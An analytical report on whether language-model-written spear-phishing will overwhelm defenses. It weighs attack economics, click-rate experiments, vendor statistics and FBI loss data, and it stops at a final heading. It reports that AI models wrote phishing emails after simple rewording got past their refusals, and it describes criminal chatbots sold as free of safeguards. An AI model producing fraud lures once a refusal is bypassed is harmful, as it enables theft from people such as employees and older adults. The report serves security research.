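# Will AI-generated spear-phishing overwhelm human and technical defenses?

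## What the claim says, and why targeted phishing used to be rare

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as someone trustworthy, such as a bank or an employer, to get the reader to click a link, give up a login, run a file or send money. The definition from NIST, the US standards agency, centers on the theft of sensitive data such as bank account numbers, but some of the costliest cases involve no stolen data.

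Most phishing sends the same message to many people. In spear-phishing, the sender tailors the message with facts about the recipient, such as a manager's name or a current project. Business email compromise is fraud in which the attacker poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment, often with no link or malware. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $3 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025, second only to investment fraud.

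A spear-phishing attack is a chain of steps, and the attacker earns nothing unless every step works. Suppose he picks an accounts clerk at a construction firm, reads her public profile and her employer's website, and learns the name of a supplier. He then writes a lure (the text and pretext of the message) that poses as a note from that supplier about a revised invoice. The email has to get past the firm's spam filter, and the clerk has to believe it. It might link to a copy of the firm's login page, where she types in her password, or it might ask her to pay the invoice into a new account. Either way, the attacker still has to end up with money that nobody can recover.

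Researchers mostly measure the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link. They know far less about the conversion rate, the share of clicks that end in money or access for the attacker.

Language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now do the research and the writing for a few cents per target. Hence the claim that they will overwhelm the defenses. To be worth worrying about, "overwhelm" has to mean losses that rise faster than defenses can contain them. Ten times as many lures, all of them well written, would not meet that test if login systems and banks stopped the extra attacks before any money moved. The argument needs four premises:

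1. Language models make it cheap to target individuals.
2. The lures they write work about as well as a skilled person's.
3. Attackers adopt them, and losses rise as a result.
4. The defenses fail to stop the additional attacks.

### Why most people never saw a tailored attack

Around 2010, close to two billion people used the internet, most of them carelessly, yet only a small fraction came to harm each year. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research thought attackers' costs explained this. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) separated scalable attacks, such as bulk email, whose cost barely rises with the number of people attacked, from non-scalable ones, which take effort per person, so that researching twice as many people costs twice as much. Herley's later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, explicitly classed spear-phishing as non-scalable.

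His example is a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If that campaign broke even, an attacker who spent the same money on an hour of minimum-wage labor per target would reach 386 people. Tailoring does raise the success rate, from 16% for generic phishing emails to 72% for targeted ones in an experiment Herley cites, but that 4.5-fold gain is far smaller than the roughly 100,000-fold loss in reach. Personalization would have been profitable for the spam campaign only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each message.

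A targeted attacker can solve this problem by going after richer people, but only if wealth is concentrated and the attacker can tell who has it. Herley estimates that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker* concludes that such an attacker does best to ignore nearly everyone. "Most users never see most attacks," Herley told the workshop where he presented the paper, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

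Targeted phishing could be profitable even when it was rare. eWeek's *Spear Phishing More Profitable Than Mass Spam for Cyber-Criminals* (2011) reported an estimate by Cisco, which sells security products, that revenue from targeted attacks had quadrupled in a year to $200 million while revenue from mass spam fell from $1.1 billion to $300 million. The dollar figures are doubtful, because the most detailed study Herley could find put the earnings of all the world's spammers at tens of millions of dollars a year. But a shift by criminals toward putting more effort into each target where that earns more would be consistent with his account.

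### What it costs to pursue a reply

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why 51% of the scam emails on one catalog site named Nigeria, a country that many readers already associated with scams. He argued that sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each reply commits the scammer to a long correspondence, which is wasted if the person later recognizes the scam. A ridiculous opening story keeps such people from replying.

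Behind this is a break-even rule. Pursuing everyone who replies pays only if

d > C / (G + C)

where d is the share of repliers who are real victims, C is the cost of pursuing one reply and G is the net gain from a victim. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that each pursuit costs $20 of labor and a victim hands over $2,000. A hundred pursuits cost $2,000, so at least 1% of replies must come from real victims. Cut the cost of a pursuit to $0.20 and the threshold drops to 0.01%, or one reply in 10,000.

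A scammer can also be selective about whom to pursue. Herley gives the example of an attacker who, shown one viable victim and one other person, picks the viable one 90% of the time. One person in a hundred is a viable victim, and a success gains nine times what a failure costs. The most profitable plan is then to pursue only 1.6% of the population, which catches 34% of the viable victims. If pursuit cost a tenth as much and nothing else changed, the same formula would have the attacker pursue about 17% of the population and catch about 80% of the viable victims. The number of people targeted would rise more than tenfold, but the number of victims would rise less than two and a half times, so attacks can increase much faster than the harm they cause.

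The evidence for the Nigeria explanation is incomplete. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley counted the emails scammers sent but had no data on which ones worked. The web may simply be full of beginners copying a worn-out format. That objection doesn't affect the break-even rule, which is arithmetic about costs and doesn't depend on why scammers mention Nigeria.

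### A stolen password is not yet money

Stealing a password may be easier than using it to steal money. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, start from Regulation E, a US rule that caps a consumer's liability for fraudulent electronic transfers at $50. Banks can tolerate the rule only because they can reverse transfers that require nothing more than a password. Otherwise any customer could send money to a second account, report the transfer as fraud and have the bank refund it.

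So the thief needs a mule, a person who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on by an irreversible route, often believing the job is real. In the paper's example, the thief moves $9,000 to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires on $8,100. Once the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who ends up $8,100 poorer. Most mules get only one transfer. Florêncio and Herley quote a Cisco estimate that stolen logins might exceed mule capacity by as much as 10,000 to 1, and they note that sellers offered logins for 5% of the account balance or less. Nobody would sell at that price if emptying the account were simple. If the supply of mules limits how much thieves can steal, better phishing only gives them more logins they cannot use.

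They confined the argument to the bank accounts of US consumers, and it is weaker elsewhere. Regulation E does not cover businesses, and in business email compromise the victim's own staff send the payment. Cryptocurrency also lets thieves receive payments that no bank can reverse. Cryptocurrency scams accounted for $11.36 billion of more than $20 billion in total losses, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of the FBI's report for 2025. The bottleneck has probably eased since 2011, but it is unclear by how much.

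### What language models make cheaper

About four months after ChatGPT appeared, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan applied Herley's reasoning to it in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023). They thought that the popular experiment of the day, having ChatGPT write phishing emails and counting the clicks, missed the real risk. Scammers already got enough replies, but they lacked the time for the weeks or months of conversation needed to persuade a stranger to send money. A chatbot can hold that conversation, and one scammer with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of them at once, in any language.

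That cuts the cost of the pursuit from $20 to $0.20 and removes the reason for the silly opening. When talking to doubters costs almost nothing, the scammer can tell a plausible story and draw in people who would have dismissed a Nigerian prince email. On this view, the main change comes after the first contact, and better lures are a side effect.

The essay is a forecast and offers no data, but the FBI's 2025 figures give it some support. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports AI-linked losses of $632 million in investment scams, many of which depend on long conversations, compared with just over $30 million in business email compromise. Both figures may be too low, because victims often cannot tell that AI was involved. Schneier and Raghavan expect a bad period, after which defense "can and will catch up".

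### A profit model for AI spear-phishing

Schneier is also one of the authors of the most explicit attempt to price the whole business. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, built a tool that looks a person up online, writes a tailored email and sends it, and they compared its click rate among recruited volunteers with that of emails by human experts. They then estimated the phisher's earnings:

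profit per email = click rate × conversion rate × payoff − wage × time − computing and other fixed costs

The wage stands for what the phisher could earn in an ordinary job, so a profit of zero means phishing earns as much as that job would. The case below uses their payoff of $136 per victim, their middle conversion rate of 2.35% and a global average wage of $2.25 an hour.

| | Fully automated AI | Human expert |
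|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| Expected revenue per email | $1.72 | $1.73 |
| Fixed costs per email | $0.05 | $0.01 |
| Time per email | 1 minute ($0.0375) | 30 minutes ($1.125) |
| Profit per email | $1.63 | $0.60 |
| Profit per hour | about $98 | about $1.20 |

An AI email brings in a cent less than an expert's. The AI operator's whole advantage is speed, since he sends sixty emails an hour while the expert sends two. Spear-phishing is still not as cheap as spam. Each AI email uses four cents of computing, which is 2,000 times the ceiling Herley calculated for personalizing a spam campaign. The lower cost makes it worthwhile to target the middle of the market, people who were never worth half an hour of a skilled criminal's time but are worth spending five cents on.

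The dollar figures may be unreliable because Heiding and colleagues found no credible conversion rate for phishing. They instead used rates from ordinary online marketing, which run from 0.6% in real estate to 7.9% in food and drink. Across that range, AI phishing makes $21 to $342 an hour after labor costs if the phisher's time is valued at $2.25 an hour. If it is valued at the average US wage of $34.55, AI phishing loses $11.20 an hour at the lowest conversion rate.

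The model also does badly on a cross-check. By the same formula, the study's generic control emails, with their 11.5% click rate, would earn about 37 cents each, while the emails in Herley's spam campaign earned $0.000008 each. Spam and phishing are different businesses, but a gap of more than 40,000-fold needs explaining. Delivery is part of the explanation. The researchers reworded their control email until every mail program they tried accepted it, and their formula doesn't account for emails that never arrive.

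The comparison with human experts also overstates the AI's advantage. Half an hour is close to the 34 minutes that the team averaged when it researched and wrote to four people by hand. But the expert emails in the experiment pitched a cross-disciplinary project meant to suit a wide range of research interests, and such a message can go to many people with little extra work. The model also values every victim at the same $136, but Herley's 2010 paper argued that anyone paying for skilled labor should choose richer targets. An expert who picked targets worth about $3,900 each would match the AI's $98 an hour.

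Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the tool costs $16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour. At the $2.25 wage, an AI campaign recovers that sum after 2,832 targets with the highest conversion rate, 9,878 with the middle one and 45,860 with the lowest. They also say that AI overtakes the human expert at around 5,000 targets whatever the conversion rate, but their hourly figures put the crossover nearer 15,500. Writing that many emails would take the expert almost four years of full-time work. The development cost is a modest obstacle for a gang of any size.

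The biggest omission is the work after the click, and the authors acknowledge that leaving it out makes their profit estimates too high. Suppose each click requires thirty minutes of someone's time to try the stolen login, keep the victim talking or find a money mule. The AI operator's profit then falls from $98 an hour to about $3.60, and the human expert roughly breaks even. Most of the gain from automating the lure disappears unless software also takes over the follow-up work, which Schneier and Raghavan singled out in 2023.

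## Does AI write spear-phishing as well as people do?

The profit model uses nearly the same click rate, about 54%, for the AI's emails and the human expert's. Both figures come from one experiment with 101 volunteers. In a far larger field trial, emails that a researcher wrote by hand had more than twice the click rate of emails from language models. The comparison depends heavily on which language model writes the emails and how much work the human puts in.

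### People won the early contests

For *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models* (2024), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues recruited 112 people on and around university campuses. The volunteers listed their hobbies, the brands they had recently bought from and the newsletters they received, which the researchers used to personalize the emails. A control group got ordinary phishing emails from online databases. The other groups got emails written by GPT-4, by human experts, or by GPT-4 with the experts' guidance. The experts followed the V-Triad, a set of rules by co-author Arun Vishwanath for making an email credible, relevant to its reader and consistent with what the reader expects.

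The generic emails drew clicks from 19–28% of recipients, GPT-4's from 30–44% and the experts' from 69–79%. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, a Schneier on Security essay about the study, puts the rates at 37% for GPT-4 and 74% for the experts, which is twice as high. GPT-4 with the experts' guidance got 43–81%. That range is too wide to show whether the guidance brought GPT-4 up to the experts' level, but even its low end is close to the top of the range for GPT-4 alone. If the gain is real, some of the experts' skill can be written into a prompt and reused for free.

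People also narrowly won a contest that IBM ran in 2023. Stephanie Carruthers, who writes phishing emails for the company's security-testing team, got one from ChatGPT with five prompts in five minutes. Her team usually takes about 16 hours to write one. Each side's email went to more than 800 employees of a healthcare company. The Decoder's *AI-generated phishing emails are closing in on human effectiveness, IBM study reveals* reproduces IBM's chart, which shows click rates of 14% for the human email and 11% for ChatGPT's. Employees also reported ChatGPT's email as suspicious more often. Two other companies had agreed to take part but withdrew after reading the emails because they expected too many of their staff to click.

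The human team read the company's blog, found a new employee wellness program and wrote a short survey about it. ChatGPT chose career advancement, a topic that would suit almost any employer. With about 800 recipients per email, chance alone would produce a gap of three points or more about 7% of the time. Each side also sent only one email, so the test compared those two emails more than it compared human and AI writing in general.

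The time saving is also less impressive than it looks. Kosinski and Carruthers explain in *With generative AI, social engineering gets more dangerous—and harder to spot* that much of the 16 hours goes to researching the targets, which ChatGPT did not do for the contest. Carruthers recalls thinking in 2022 that AI could not take her job until it could understand a person and build a campaign around them.

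### The experiment that found parity

Heiding's team then built a tool that did roughly that. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues first reported the results in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). The 2026 article with the profit model is the journal version.

The 101 volunteers, again from universities, gave their affiliation and field of work and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. GPT-4o searched the web for each person in the AI groups, usually stopping after two to five sources, and compiled a profile. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote the emails from a long prompt that included the V-Triad's advice. Most models refused openly criminal requests, but simple rewording got around the refusals.

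Heiding and colleagues report click rates of 12% for the generic email, 54% for the human experts' emails, 54% for the fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that people could edit before sending. Checking and editing took an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds per email and made no measurable difference. Among people who explained their decision, about 40% in the AI groups said the personal details made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group.

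The experiment is good evidence that tailored emails get more clicks than a generic one, since the gap between 54% and 12% is too large to be explained by chance, but it is weak evidence that AI equals human experts. Only 24 people received the experts' email and 13 of them clicked, so the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 72%. The true difference between the AI and the experts could be almost 28 percentage points in either direction.

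The experts also had an easier task than spear-phishing usually involves, because they wrote one well-targeted, cross-disciplinary pitch for everyone in their group. The AI researched each person and wrote about that person's own work. The two approaches tied, but the experiment didn't test how experts would do if they also researched each target.

A formatting mistake also makes the comparison less reliable. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended past the intended words and made the rest of the message clickable. Eight of the 11 people who got those emails clicked (72%), compared with 5 of the 13 who got the email as intended (38%). The difference could be due to chance. If the mistake did attract clicks, the experts' 54% is too high and the AI outperformed them rather than matching them.

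Between the two studies, which were about a year apart, the click rate for AI-written emails rose from 37% to 54%, while the rate for expert-written emails fell from 74% to 54%. More than half of the gap therefore closed because the human emails did worse. The studies used different volunteers and different emails, so neither change is much evidence of a trend.

### A vendor's contests and a trial with older people

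A falling human score also complicates the best-known claim that AI has overtaken people. Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, sends simulated attacks to its customers' employees. Its *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) compares AI with the company's red team, the staff who write those attacks. In 2023, 2.9% of recipients clicked on the AI's emails and 4.2% on the red team's. The rates were 2.1% and 2.3% in November 2024, and 2.78% and 2.25% in March 2025. Hoxhunt describes the change since 2023 as a 55% improvement relative to humans.

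Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt's research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* points out that over the two years, the human red team's rate almost halved, while the AI's ended slightly below where it began. If the red team's rate had stayed at 4.2%, the AI of March 2025 would have trailed it by a third. The recipients were all in Hoxhunt's training program, so they may have learned to recognize the red team's style.

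But Hoxhunt switched after 2023 from single ChatGPT prompts to agents that knew each recipient's role and country. Only the last two contests are properly comparable, and between them the AI's click rate rose by about a third in four months while the red team's hardly moved. That looks like real progress by the AI, though it had some human help, because one of the agent's two tasks was to improve attacks that people had already written.

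Employees in training are probably harder to fool than the general public. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025). Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link. The paper calls these people "compromised", but the link led only to an explanation of the study.

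The trial shows that AI-written emails can fool some older people, but it had no human-written emails for comparison. The emails came from templates, such as an offer of free coffee at a charity event, so they resemble generic phishing more than spear-phishing. Eight of the 91 emails from Meta's models worked, and none of the 73 from OpenAI's and DeepSeek's did. With so few clicks, the difference may be due more to the pitch than to the model.

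### A field trial with 7,700 employees

The largest test of AI spear-phishing was part of regular phishing training at TU Braunschweig, a German university. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues describe it in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference of August 2026. They started with only 7,741 staff email addresses. Their software searched the web for each address, read the first five results, and found public information for 4,010 addresses, about half. For those people, small open models extracted the relevant facts, wrote a profile, chose a suitable fake sender and composed an email. This took about 50 hours on one graphics card and cost around $120, or three cents per email.

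For comparison, a senior security researcher wrote emails by hand to 100 randomly chosen employees and had five minutes to research each person and two minutes to write. Two generic emails went to the remaining employees: a password-reset message based on earlier training exercises and a staff survey written by GPT-4o.

| | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
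| Spear-phishing by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic email by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic email by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper's headline figure for AI spear-phishing is 10.0% because it divides clicks by emails sent instead of emails delivered. The human's lead is too large to be explained by the small sample, since 24 clicks in 99 emails is compatible with a true click rate of 17% to 34%.

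The benefit of personalization is less certain. Czybik and colleagues write in their conference abstract that AI spear-phishing "almost triples" the click rate. The full text gives a ratio of 2.74, but that figure includes human-written spear-phishing as well as the AI's. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the study, gives a ratio of 2.4 on its news page *AI Goes Phishing*, which matches 10.0% divided by the 4.1% for the human-written generic email.

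All three versions compare different kinds of people. About 85% of the generic emails went to staff with no public information, who clicked on only 3.6% of them. Staff with public information clicked on 5.9% of theirs (32 of 547). The AI's 10.4% click rate is about 1.8 times that. This estimate is rough because it depends on only 32 clicks, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.5.

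The gain also nearly disappeared among people with the most public information, where AI spear-phishing drew 6.3% against 5.5% for the generic emails. The rates were 12.7% and 5.5% among people with little public information, and 12.1% and 6.6% in the middle group. Czybik and colleagues compared the wording of the profiles and the emails and concluded that the models, when given a long profile, paraphrased more and drifted from the specific facts. The differences in wording were small, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

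A survey supports the idea that the quality of the details matters. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 US workers for facts about their jobs and had GPT-4o write phishing emails using four increasing amounts of that information. With each step up, the odds that a worker would choose to open the link rose 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. Workers found a message convincing when the details matched their role and routine, and suspicious when the details were wrong or vague. However, the workers knew the emails were fake and only said what they would do. They also supplied the facts themselves, while the models in Braunschweig had to piece facts together from web pages.

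### Why the two studies disagree

Heiding's team found a tie between AI and human experts, while Czybik's team in Braunschweig found the human far ahead. The Braunschweig researcher wrote a separate email to each person, which the experts in Heiding's earlier study did not do.

The models differed just as much. Heiding's team used two of the leading commercial models of 2024. Czybik's team used models small enough to run on one graphics card, because the university required privacy and a cautious criminal might also avoid commercial services. When Czybik's team tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles than the small models did. Heiding's tool also had an advantage because the volunteers had supplied their affiliation and field.

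The earlier study's small size may also explain some of the disagreement. With 25 people per group, it could easily have missed a gap like the human's lead of about 14 percentage points in Braunschweig.

The staff in Braunschweig had regular phishing training and had been warned about the exercise a week ahead. That helps explain why their click rates were so much lower than the volunteers', but the warning applied to AI and human emails alike, so it doesn't explain why the human's emails did better than the AI's.

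Czybik's trial is the better test of what a human spear-phisher can do and Heiding's of what a good model can do, but neither compares a good model with a person who researches every target. Even the studies published in 2026 used models far behind today's, so 10% is probably too low for an attacker who uses a current one. Czybik and colleagues treat their hand-written emails as an upper bound for better models, but seven minutes per target is a modest effort, and a better-informed email might well beat 24%.

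### A worse lure can still pay better

Whether AI matches human writers may not matter much to a criminal who wants money. The table below applies the previous section's profit model to the Braunschweig click rates, with the same payoff, conversion rate, wage and fixed costs.

| | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 10.0% | 24.2% |
| Time per email | 1 minute | 7 minutes |
| Profit per email | $0.23 | $0.50 |
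| Profit per hour | about $14 | about $4 |

The human earns twice as much from each email, but the AI operator sends seven emails in the time the human takes to send one. The AI's click rate could fall to about 5% before the two earned the same per hour. So the second premise, that AI lures work about as well as a skilled person's, is stronger than necessary, because lures that work less than half as well can still earn more per hour.

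Personalization also pays for itself under these assumptions. Raising the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4% adds about 14 cents of expected revenue per email and costs three cents. But for the people with the most public information, the gain is about 2.8 cents, slightly less than the cost.

The AI's lead shrinks again once the calculation includes the work after the click. With thirty minutes of human labor per click, an attacker using AI makes about $1.80 an hour and one working without it about $1. The lead also depends on a steady supply of new targets. An attacker who wants to break into one particular company soon runs out of employees to write to. Click rate then matters more than speed, so a person who researches each target still has the advantage over the models tested in Braunschweig.

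## Are attackers using it, and are losses rising because of it?

Lures that cost a few cents and work moderately well should appeal to criminals. It is hard to tell whether criminals have adopted them, because "AI phishing" statistics measure different things. Some count emails that a language model seems to have written or laid out, and a few cover AI-personalized spear-phishing. Figures for breaches and stolen money usually don't record how the attacker wrote the lure. The third premise is about losses, so a rise in AI-written text is only weak evidence for it.

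### How much phishing AI writes

The most dramatic figures come from companies that sell protection. SlashNext, an email-security company, reported a 4,151% rise in phishing since ChatGPT's release, but that figure doesn't show who or what wrote the emails. Hoxhunt, the training vendor that ran the contests between AI and its red team, examined phishing emails that got past filters in 2024 and found signs of AI in 0.7–4.7% of them.

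The share stayed under 5% for most of 2025. It rose from 4% in November to 56% in December, then fell to 40% in January 2026, according to Hoxhunt's annual review, *Phishing Trends Report (Updated for 2026)* (Baker and Cartier, 2026).

Hoxhunt's analysts rely heavily on the code behind an email or its landing page to judge whether AI generated it. Language models tend to label sections of the code with comments such as "Main Content", which the recipient never sees. Other signs are emoji next to the requested action, buttons with rounded corners, highlighted boxes with a thick left border, and polished, formal prose.

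A two-line plain-text email from a fake chief executive has no such code, so a model could write it without leaving most of these signs. The method also cannot detect AI use when a model only researched the target. But the count may include some emails made without AI, because human designers use rounded buttons too.

November's sample was smaller than December's, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large jump. Many phishers buy kits of ready-made emails and fake sites. If the maker of a popular kit used AI to redesign its templates, the share could shift within weeks without thousands of criminals each adopting AI.

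More AI-written phishing also need not mean more phishing overall. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counts the phishing sites that its members and the public report. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Reports* show 853,244 sites in the last quarter of 2025, 4% fewer than in the previous quarter. Hoxhunt's December jump fell in that last quarter. The decline suggests that criminals were using AI more to replace old templates than to add new attacks, although APWG's figures count sites, not emails.

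These emails also weren't spear-phishing; Baker and Cartier describe them as mass campaigns. The most common theme, at 18.6%, was a fake offer such as a free phone or airline rewards, and another 13.1% posed as banks, insurers or payment companies.

Attackers personalize some of this mail, often with templates that have blanks for the recipient's details. When the software fails to fill a blank, the recipient sees "##victimdomain##" where the employer's web domain should be. Hoxhunt saw no decline in such mistakes during 2025 and concluded that attackers had not yet mastered personalization with AI. A simpler explanation is that many attackers weren't using a model to personalize their emails, since a model that writes each email separately has no blanks to fill. But Hoxhunt sees only the emails that employees report, and employees are least likely to report a convincing email about a real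 project.

### Where Microsoft's 54% comes from

The best-known figure for how well AI phishing works appears in Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025*, which says that AI-automated phishing emails "achieved 54% click-through rates compared to 12% for standard attempts" (Microsoft, 2025). The figure reads like a measurement of real attacks because it appears in a passage on how phishing changed over the past year, and Microsoft screens five billion emails a day.

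Both numbers match those from Heiding's experiment with 101 volunteers. In the same paragraph, Microsoft cites the study's 2024 preprint for the claim that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable.

The 12% was for the generic control email, and Microsoft leaves out that the human experts also got 54%. The 4.5-fold difference is therefore between tailored and generic emails, though a reader could easily take "standard attempts" to mean phishing written by people and attribute the difference to AI. The profitability figure comes from the study's economic model, not from criminals' actual earnings.

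Microsoft also suggests that AI-written lures may explain a 32% rise in identity attacks (attempts to take over accounts) in the first half of 2025, but its own breakdown makes this unlikely. In more than 97% of identity attacks, attackers were guessing passwords, which requires no lure. Even if every other attack was new and used AI, those attacks would account for only about four of the 32 percentage points.

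### What criminals can buy

From 2023, sellers on criminal forums advertised chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT as free of ChatGPT's safeguards. This probably gave phishers only a small advantage, because researchers had already produced good enough phishing text by rewording requests or using small open models. Criminals who can already get the text may be more willing to pay for the rest of the attack.

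EvilTokens, a subscription service for taking over Microsoft 365 accounts, sells much of the rest. It uses device-code phishing, in which the victim unknowingly approves the attacker's login on Microsoft's real site. According to Paubox, an email-security company, EvilTokens launched on Telegram in mid-February 2026 with tiers priced at $600, $1,000 and $1,500. The package includes AI-generated lures, campaign templates and real-time tracking of targets. The cheapest tier costs less than 4% of what Heiding's team estimated for building its own tool.

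The service also automates some of the labor-intensive work after a victim clicks. According to Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, Microsoft found in April 2026 that AI personalized the lures, the attacks succeeded significantly more often than earlier device-code phishing, and software automatically registered a device on the victim's account so that the attacker kept access.

The security company Huntress counted 1,380% more device-code phishing in January–April 2026 than in the second half of 2025, a rise of about 15-fold. Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* links the increase to AI, but the figure counts all phishing that uses this login trick, whether or not AI wrote the email. The trick was already spreading before EvilTokens existed. Microsoft recorded 93% of one year's device-code phishing in the second half of that year, which implies a similar rise,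 13-fold, from the first half.

The evidence that AI personalized the lures is more suggestive. Huntress found 344 victim organizations in a single wave, and no two lures were identical. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) treats this variety as a sign that attackers used generative AI to personalize messages at scale. That is plausible, although a template that swaps names and phrases would also make every lure different. Together with Microsoft's finding, this variety makes EvilTokens the best evidence here that criminals use AI-personalized phishing in volume. It doesn't show how many victims would have fallen for an ordinary lure, or how much money they lost.

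Most attacks were still much cruder. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft counted about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks, most of them low-effort, generic messages. It called device-code phishing an emerging technique that had not yet reached the scale of the quarter's main trends.

### What an AI developer can see

AI developers can observe misuse directly, but only of their own models. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, shared data with the telecommunications company Verizon on 793 users it had sanctioned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, the *2026 DBIR* (2026), sorts the techniques these users sought AI help with. Of 837 instances of techniques for getting into a victim's systems, 44% were phishing and 32% were exploiting software flaws. Anthropic placed fewer than 1% of the users in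 its two highest risk categories.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 banned accounts. Anthropic concludes from the analysis that attackers are using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations, which may affect the damage more than the opening email does.

So phishing is a common use of AI among the attackers Anthropic caught, but it is unclear how common it is among criminals in general. Phishing may escape notice more often than malware because a request for a polite email about an invoice looks harmless. The 832 cases also include only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment, and criminals who run open models on their own computers never appear in any developer's data.

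### How breaches begin

Verizon analyzed more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries and found that 16% began with phishing, the same share as a year earlier. That share should be growing if AI lures were overwhelming organizations. Another 6% of breaches began with pretexting, in which the attacker builds a false relationship with the victim, often by phone, and this share was also about the same as the year before. The share that began with attackers exploiting software flaws rose from 20% to 31%.

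Verizon infers that AI may not be raising phishing's success rate against these organizations. AI may help less-skilled attackers write better English, but that might not be enough to fool more people.

Microsoft reports similar figures from its own investigations. Phishing and other social engineering (manipulating people) started 16% of intrusions in both the year to June 2024 and the year to June 2025. The same report also gives 28% for the later year, apparently measured differently, so the share is less certain than the lack of change.

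Phishing could have increased even though its share of breaches held steady, if the number of breaches worldwide rose. Verizon's total cannot show whether it did, because the company also gained new contributors and collected more data. Its dataset also excludes fraud against individuals, and Verizon acknowledges that AI could have made such fraud more successful without the company noticing.

Some of Verizon's publicity garbles the report's figures. A summary line in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), gives mobile social engineering success as "up 40%", which sounds like growth over time. The report itself compares two channels in phishing simulations, where the median click rate was 40% higher for voice calls and text messages than for email. The

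 figure for calls and texts comes from only 35 simulated campaigns. The report also found that the median user in Anthropic's data sought AI help with 15 attack techniques, but Verizon's web page for the report gives this number as "15%".

### Losses rose less than attempts

The FBI's figures come closer to measuring harm. *EvilTokens And Microsoft Device Code Phishing*, an article by the security vendor Xcitium, quotes the FBI's 2024 total for business email compromise as $2.77 billion in losses from 21,442 complaints. The 2025 total was roughly 10% higher. Complaints with a reported link to AI made up only 1% of that 2025 total, which is probably an undercount.

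If AI caused the entire increase in losses, it would account for about a tenth of 2025's total. It could account for more only if losses would have fallen without AI.

Attempts have grown much faster, at least in data from Fortra, a security company that supplies APWG's figures on business email compromise. The table combines Fortra's counts of emails that ask for a wire transfer with APWG's totals for phishing sites, from APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) and earlier editions.

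| Quarter | Phishing sites reported | Wire-transfer attempts, change from previous quarter | Average amount requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 1,130,393 | – | – |
| Q3 2025 | 892,494 | +57% | $48,115 |
| Q4 2025 | 853,244 | +136% | $50,297 |
| Q1 2026 | 971,181 | −25% | $42,663 |
| Q2 2026 | 1,069,681 | +88% | $61,732 |

There were about 5% fewer phishing sites in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But wire-transfer attempts rose about fivefold, if the quarterly changes are comparable.

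Much of that growth came from one gang, Scripted Sparrow, which operates from Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye. It sends fake invoices for executive coaching, along with a forged email exchange between the coaching firm and one of the target company's executives. According to APWG, Fortra estimates that the gang sends as many as 6 million highly targeted emails a month.

A language model might help with this, but the scheme doesn't obviously need one, since the same story can work at thousands of companies once software fills in the names. APWG says the gang has a vast network of mule accounts, mostly at US banks, and does not attribute the gang's growth to AI. If mules are still as scarce as Florêncio and Herley thought in 2011, that network may explain more of the gang's success than the emails do.

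Short-term changes in these counts are a poor guide to gradual trends such as the adoption of a technology. Fortra's count of wire-transfer attempts fell 52% in March 2026, and its overall attack volume rose 151% in April. APWG's count of phishing emails also depends on people forwarding them, which mail systems sometimes prevent.

Wire-transfer attempts nearly quadrupled between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while losses reported to the FBI rose by about a tenth for the whole year. The two sources cover different victims, and some people defrauded in December may not have reported it until later. Still, the gap suggests that most of the additional attempts failed, and failed attacks do not meet the standard for "overwhelm" set at the start of this report.

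### Two ways to read the record

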